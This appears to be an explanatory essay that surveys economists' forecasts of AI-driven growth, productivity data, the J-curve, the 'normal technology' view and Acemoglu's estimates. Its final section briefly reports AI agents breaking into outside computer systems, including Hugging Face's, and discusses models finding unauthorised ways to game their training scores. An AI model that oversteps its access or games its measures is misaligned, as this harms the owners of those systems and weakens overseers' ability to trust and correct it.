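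Jones and Tonetti's results depend a good deal on how fast machines improve. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post. The post's author expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow and because they assume a fixed set of necessary tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey says the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation. But he finds nothing in it specific to AI, so he thinks it gives people who expect AI to break with the past little reason to change their minds.

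Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a more formal reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research, but new ideas become harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

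Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. In the formula above, output grows by about 4% a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 2% a year. If that share halves every year, output quadruples every year, even though the elasticity is still 0.5. Bottlenecks put a firm limit on output only if some tasks are never automated. If people kept a tenth of all tasks for ever, automation alone could multiply output by no more than 100, which would still allow several decades of very fast growth.

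But six years seems far too short. The simulation shows what fast automation would do in a simplified economy, and gives little reason to expect hospitals, builders and power companies to change as fast as software does. The opposing camps are also less separate than they may appear. Charles Jones worked on the scenarios for 2030 with Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the reply.

### What double-digit growth would need

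Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, and show that a souped-up version of a textbook model can produce it. They also expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require five things at once:

1. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
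2. People have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. They may instead spend more on goods that need people, such as personal care, or on scarce physical things such as land.
3. Someone has to buy the additional output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
5. Technology has to improve explosively because AI automates research and development.

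The condition about spending is the weak-links argument applied to what buyers spend their money on. In the example above, the price of the automated tasks falls to zero, so they make up no share of GDP and improving them further adds nothing. The condition about research may be too strict, since GATE produces explosive growth without any growth in TFP. Cyberattacks would have to do enormous damage every year to turn double-digit growth into single-digit growth. The speed of automation and the pattern of spending look like the most serious obstacles.

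Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They suspect that people in the AI industry see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy will behave the same way.

Their baseline, which they offer as an illustration rather than a forecast, is growth of 4 to 5% a year. After ten years, that would leave GDP 21 to 34% higher than the usual growth of about 2% would. Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by 1 to 2% in total over the same period. So one can reject explosive growth and still think his estimate is too low by a factor of ten or more.

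### A bet on growth by 2033

Moll bet money on his view in August 2026, when he and Andrew Ho (not the Ho who wrote about GATE) agreed a bet with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the highest level reached in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms define "per person" as per human being, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

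MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. All the amounts rise with inflation, and if MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to charity. The threshold is only half the usual one for explosive growth, but it is still demanding. MacAskill's side would lose even if growth were an extraordinary 10% every year until 2033.

The odds of 4 to 1 imply a break-even probability of 20%, since $60,000 is a fifth of the $300,000 at stake. For anyone who thinks such growth is more likely than that, MacAskill's side of the bet is better than Moll's. Neither side's own forecast need be 20%. Albanie and Cohen may well think the probability is considerably higher, since they would collect their winnings in a much richer country, where an extra $100,000 would probably matter less to them.

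## How fast AI use becomes output: normal technology and the evidence so far

MacAskill's chances of winning the bet depend largely on how quickly firms can turn AI's abilities into output. A company can start using a new model within minutes, but reorganising its work around the model may take years. Acemoglu illustrates the delay with speech recognition in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese website Huxiu published in translation. By 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could take dictation with 95% accuracy, yet consumers gained little from it over the next twenty years. He blames corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and incompatible software. The program's errors probably mattered too, since users still had to correct one word in twenty.

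Electricity is the more famous example. Early factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that electric power allowed a different kind of factory, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign the old one. AI creates similar work. A shop that wants AI to handle refunds has to connect it to the payment records, decide which refunds need a person's approval, and retrain its staff. Acemoglu warned in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026) that such integration costs can use up the gains even when automation is widespread.

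### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this preparatory work also distorts productivity statistics. They call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and later rises steeply. Syverson (2026) explains that training staff and redesigning a business are investments, but standard accounts treat them as ordinary expenses.

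Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million worth of goods a year. It then assigns five of them to spend a year redesigning its processes around AI instead of doing their usual jobs. Output falls to $9.5 million with the same workforce, so productivity appears to fall by 5%. If the five had built a new office instead, statisticians would have counted the office as about $500,000 of output, and measured productivity would not have changed.

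The next year all 100 are back at work and the new processes raise output to $10.3 million. Measured productivity rises by more than 8%, although the true rise is at most 3%. Part of that 3% is a return on the redesign, which the accounts do not record as an asset.

For some earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that the period of understated productivity could last well over a decade. Weak figures today are equally compatible with large gains later and with small ones, because a technology that never produces large gains would also start with a dip in measured productivity. To tell the two apart early on, we would need to know how much firms are investing in training and reorganisation, which the accounts don't measure.

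### AI as normal technology

Outside economics, the best-known argument that AI's effects will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions can stay in control of AI, and that it will change the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

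They divide the process into four stages. The examples come from slides for a World Bank conference by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

1. **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn these into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. **Adoption:** people begin to use the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves.
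4. **Diffusion:** organisations, habits and laws adapt. Software might become extremely personalised, for example.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention does little to speed up the last two. Safety is one limit, and Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied attempts to use AI in hospitals. Institutions are another limit, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

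They also argue that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job, because earlier software has already captured the easy gains and regulation keeps many of the remaining bottlenecks in place. In competitive fields, the savings may cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents twice as fast, they may file twice as many.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A better product evidently removed that barrier quite fast. It is less clear that better products could also overcome barriers such as medical liability or a company's management structure.

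### How this compares with Acemoglu

Acemoglu agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the pace, for similar reasons. He also agrees that the technology's direction shouldn't be treated as fixed. He writes in *World must carefully consider AI’s purpose* that AI can take "multiple paths", and Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. They cite *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu's book with Simon Johnson, when they warn that AI may bring inequality as earlier technologies did.

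Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor differ more on policy. Acemoglu wants to steer companies away from automation by taxing labour and capital equally, taxing digital advertising and subsidising tools that help workers. Narayanan and Kapoor put more emphasis on how people deploy AI and on making society resilient to harms nobody can predict.

Unlike Acemoglu, "AI as Normal Technology" gives no figure for the next ten years. It compares AI's eventual effects to those of the industrial revolution, and its predictions about work are, by its own description, more aggressive than those of most economists who study the subject. Someone could accept everything in the essay and still think Acemoglu's 0.66% is far too low.

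Rapid progress in AI would also weaken Acemoglu's argument more than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because his relies partly on the limits of current models. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do), and that current models perform badly on too much real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. That makes their view more robust but also harder to test, since a few years of slow growth and a few years of astonishing inventions would both fit it.

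Their exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it and that it would not overcome the outside bottlenecks anyway, though they admitted it would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework by July 2026 "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs. He said people should take self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

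### Are the gains already visible?

US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson. If the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that productivity growth in US private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Marketplace (2025) reported growth of 2.7% in 2024.

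*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter post by one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, presents the pickup as the beginning of an AI boom, though its subtitle says the title should have read "probably here". But Brynjolfsson would win the bet whatever caused the growth, so a win would not show that AI was responsible.

Faster growth in the industries that use AI most would be better evidence. Syverson looked for this using a 2025 Census Bureau survey, in which adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. He compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. The sectors that adopted more AI improved more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

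The main exception was retail, which improved a lot with little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that dropping it puts him on "thin statistical ice". Much of the later period also came before generative AI, so even a strong correlation could reflect something else these sectors have in common.

The timing is also a problem, because productivity growth sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release and while investment in AI was still small. Syverson mentions another possible cause, the surge in new businesses and job changes after the pandemic. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They still think large and lasting effects are likely in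 the future.

Some of the pickup may come from firms using the same workers and machines more intensively when demand is strong, rather than from better technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for either intensity of use or changes in hours. Syverson writes that TFP has followed the same pattern as labour productivity, but Fortune (2026) reports that it has struggled to grow since a surge after the pandemic. They may be using different measures of TFP, only some of which adjust for how intensively firms use their inputs.

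Limited use of AI would explain a small effect on output. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI little or not at all. In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that the pace of adoption depended on firms rather than the technology, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). In an Atlanta Fed survey described by Fortune, about 750 executives reported larger productivity gains than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributes the gap to delays in output, as the J-curve would predict. Executives may also overestimate what AI has done for them.

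### Investment is not productivity

Spending on AI is much easier to find in the statistics. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the boom had raised GDP by only 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

Most of the difference is due to imports. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which the GDP calculation subtracts. Firms' investment in data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The stock market boom raises the total effect on GDP to 0.6%, because people who feel richer spend more.

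These figures are not comparable with Acemoglu's, because Furman's simulation covers the demand created by building data centres and by rising share prices, but not what AI does for the firms using it. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Why a few years of data settle little

On Acemoglu's estimate, AI would raise TFP by roughly 0.2% in three years, too little to detect in national statistics. Aghion and Bunel's forecast comes to about 0.7 percentage points a year if the gains arrive evenly. That is about the same as the whole acceleration in labour productivity since 2022, but the acceleration has several other possible causes.

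The gains may not arrive evenly. Arnon expects AI's contribution to peak in the early 2030s, and the J-curve could hide it for longer. The figures so far are evidence against an immediate boom, but we can't tell from them whether Acemoglu's total for the decade is right, too low by half, or too low by a factor of ten.

### What economists expect from much better AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, they came from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run official and private forecasts.

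On average, these economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They gave another 14% to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at no greater cost. Even with rapid progress, their median forecast was growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They mentioned slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

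A forecast of 3.5% seems low for such capable AI. In the earlier weak-links example, making just 14% of tasks free over 20 years would raise growth from 2% to about 3.5%. AI that can do most work would raise growth no further only if firms left much of its ability unused for decades, or if other forces slowed growth. The economists were far from certain, and their 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

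Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better models alone may therefore not resolve this disagreement. The economists' forecasts also do not support Acemoglu's figure, which Karger and colleagues place at the most sceptical end of the research.

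### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimate. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported it as a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks and raising GDP by 1 to 1.5%. The 0.55% is the adjusted figure from Acemoglu's April 2024 draft, now applied to a decade that starts two years later. The models improved greatly in those two years, so to keep the same figure he must believe that better models have barely changed how much work firms can profitably give to AI.

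Yet in July Acemoglu signed a statement by more than 200 researchers and executives that AI could transform the economy significantly and rapidly (Hemmadi, 2026, *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*). The two positions are compatible if 0.55% is his best guess and rapid change is a risk worth preparing for. But readers who know only the 0.55% figure will probably underestimate how much uncertainty he accepts.

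In the autumn Acemoglu turned to AI safety, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the debate that followed between him and the economist Joshua Gans. Acemoglu suspects that AI labs are creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. They train models to score well on measures that can never fully capture what people want, and the models find unauthorised ways to raise the score. He expects such systems to malfunction more often as people demand more of them, and would confine them to safe uses.

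Gans replies that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, a possibility AI safety researchers have long worried about. He is right that bad goals do not limit ability. He also objects that confining AI would stop most people from experimenting with it and leave discovery to a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, much as society manages flawed people.

Acemoglu and Gans's disagreement matters for growth as well as safety. If Acemoglu is right about the malfunctions, firms will have to keep paying people to check AI's work, so they will save less. His proposed restrictions would slow adoption further. But the kind of experimentation Gans wants to protect is how firms would find the new tasks that Acemoglu considers the most valuable use of AI.
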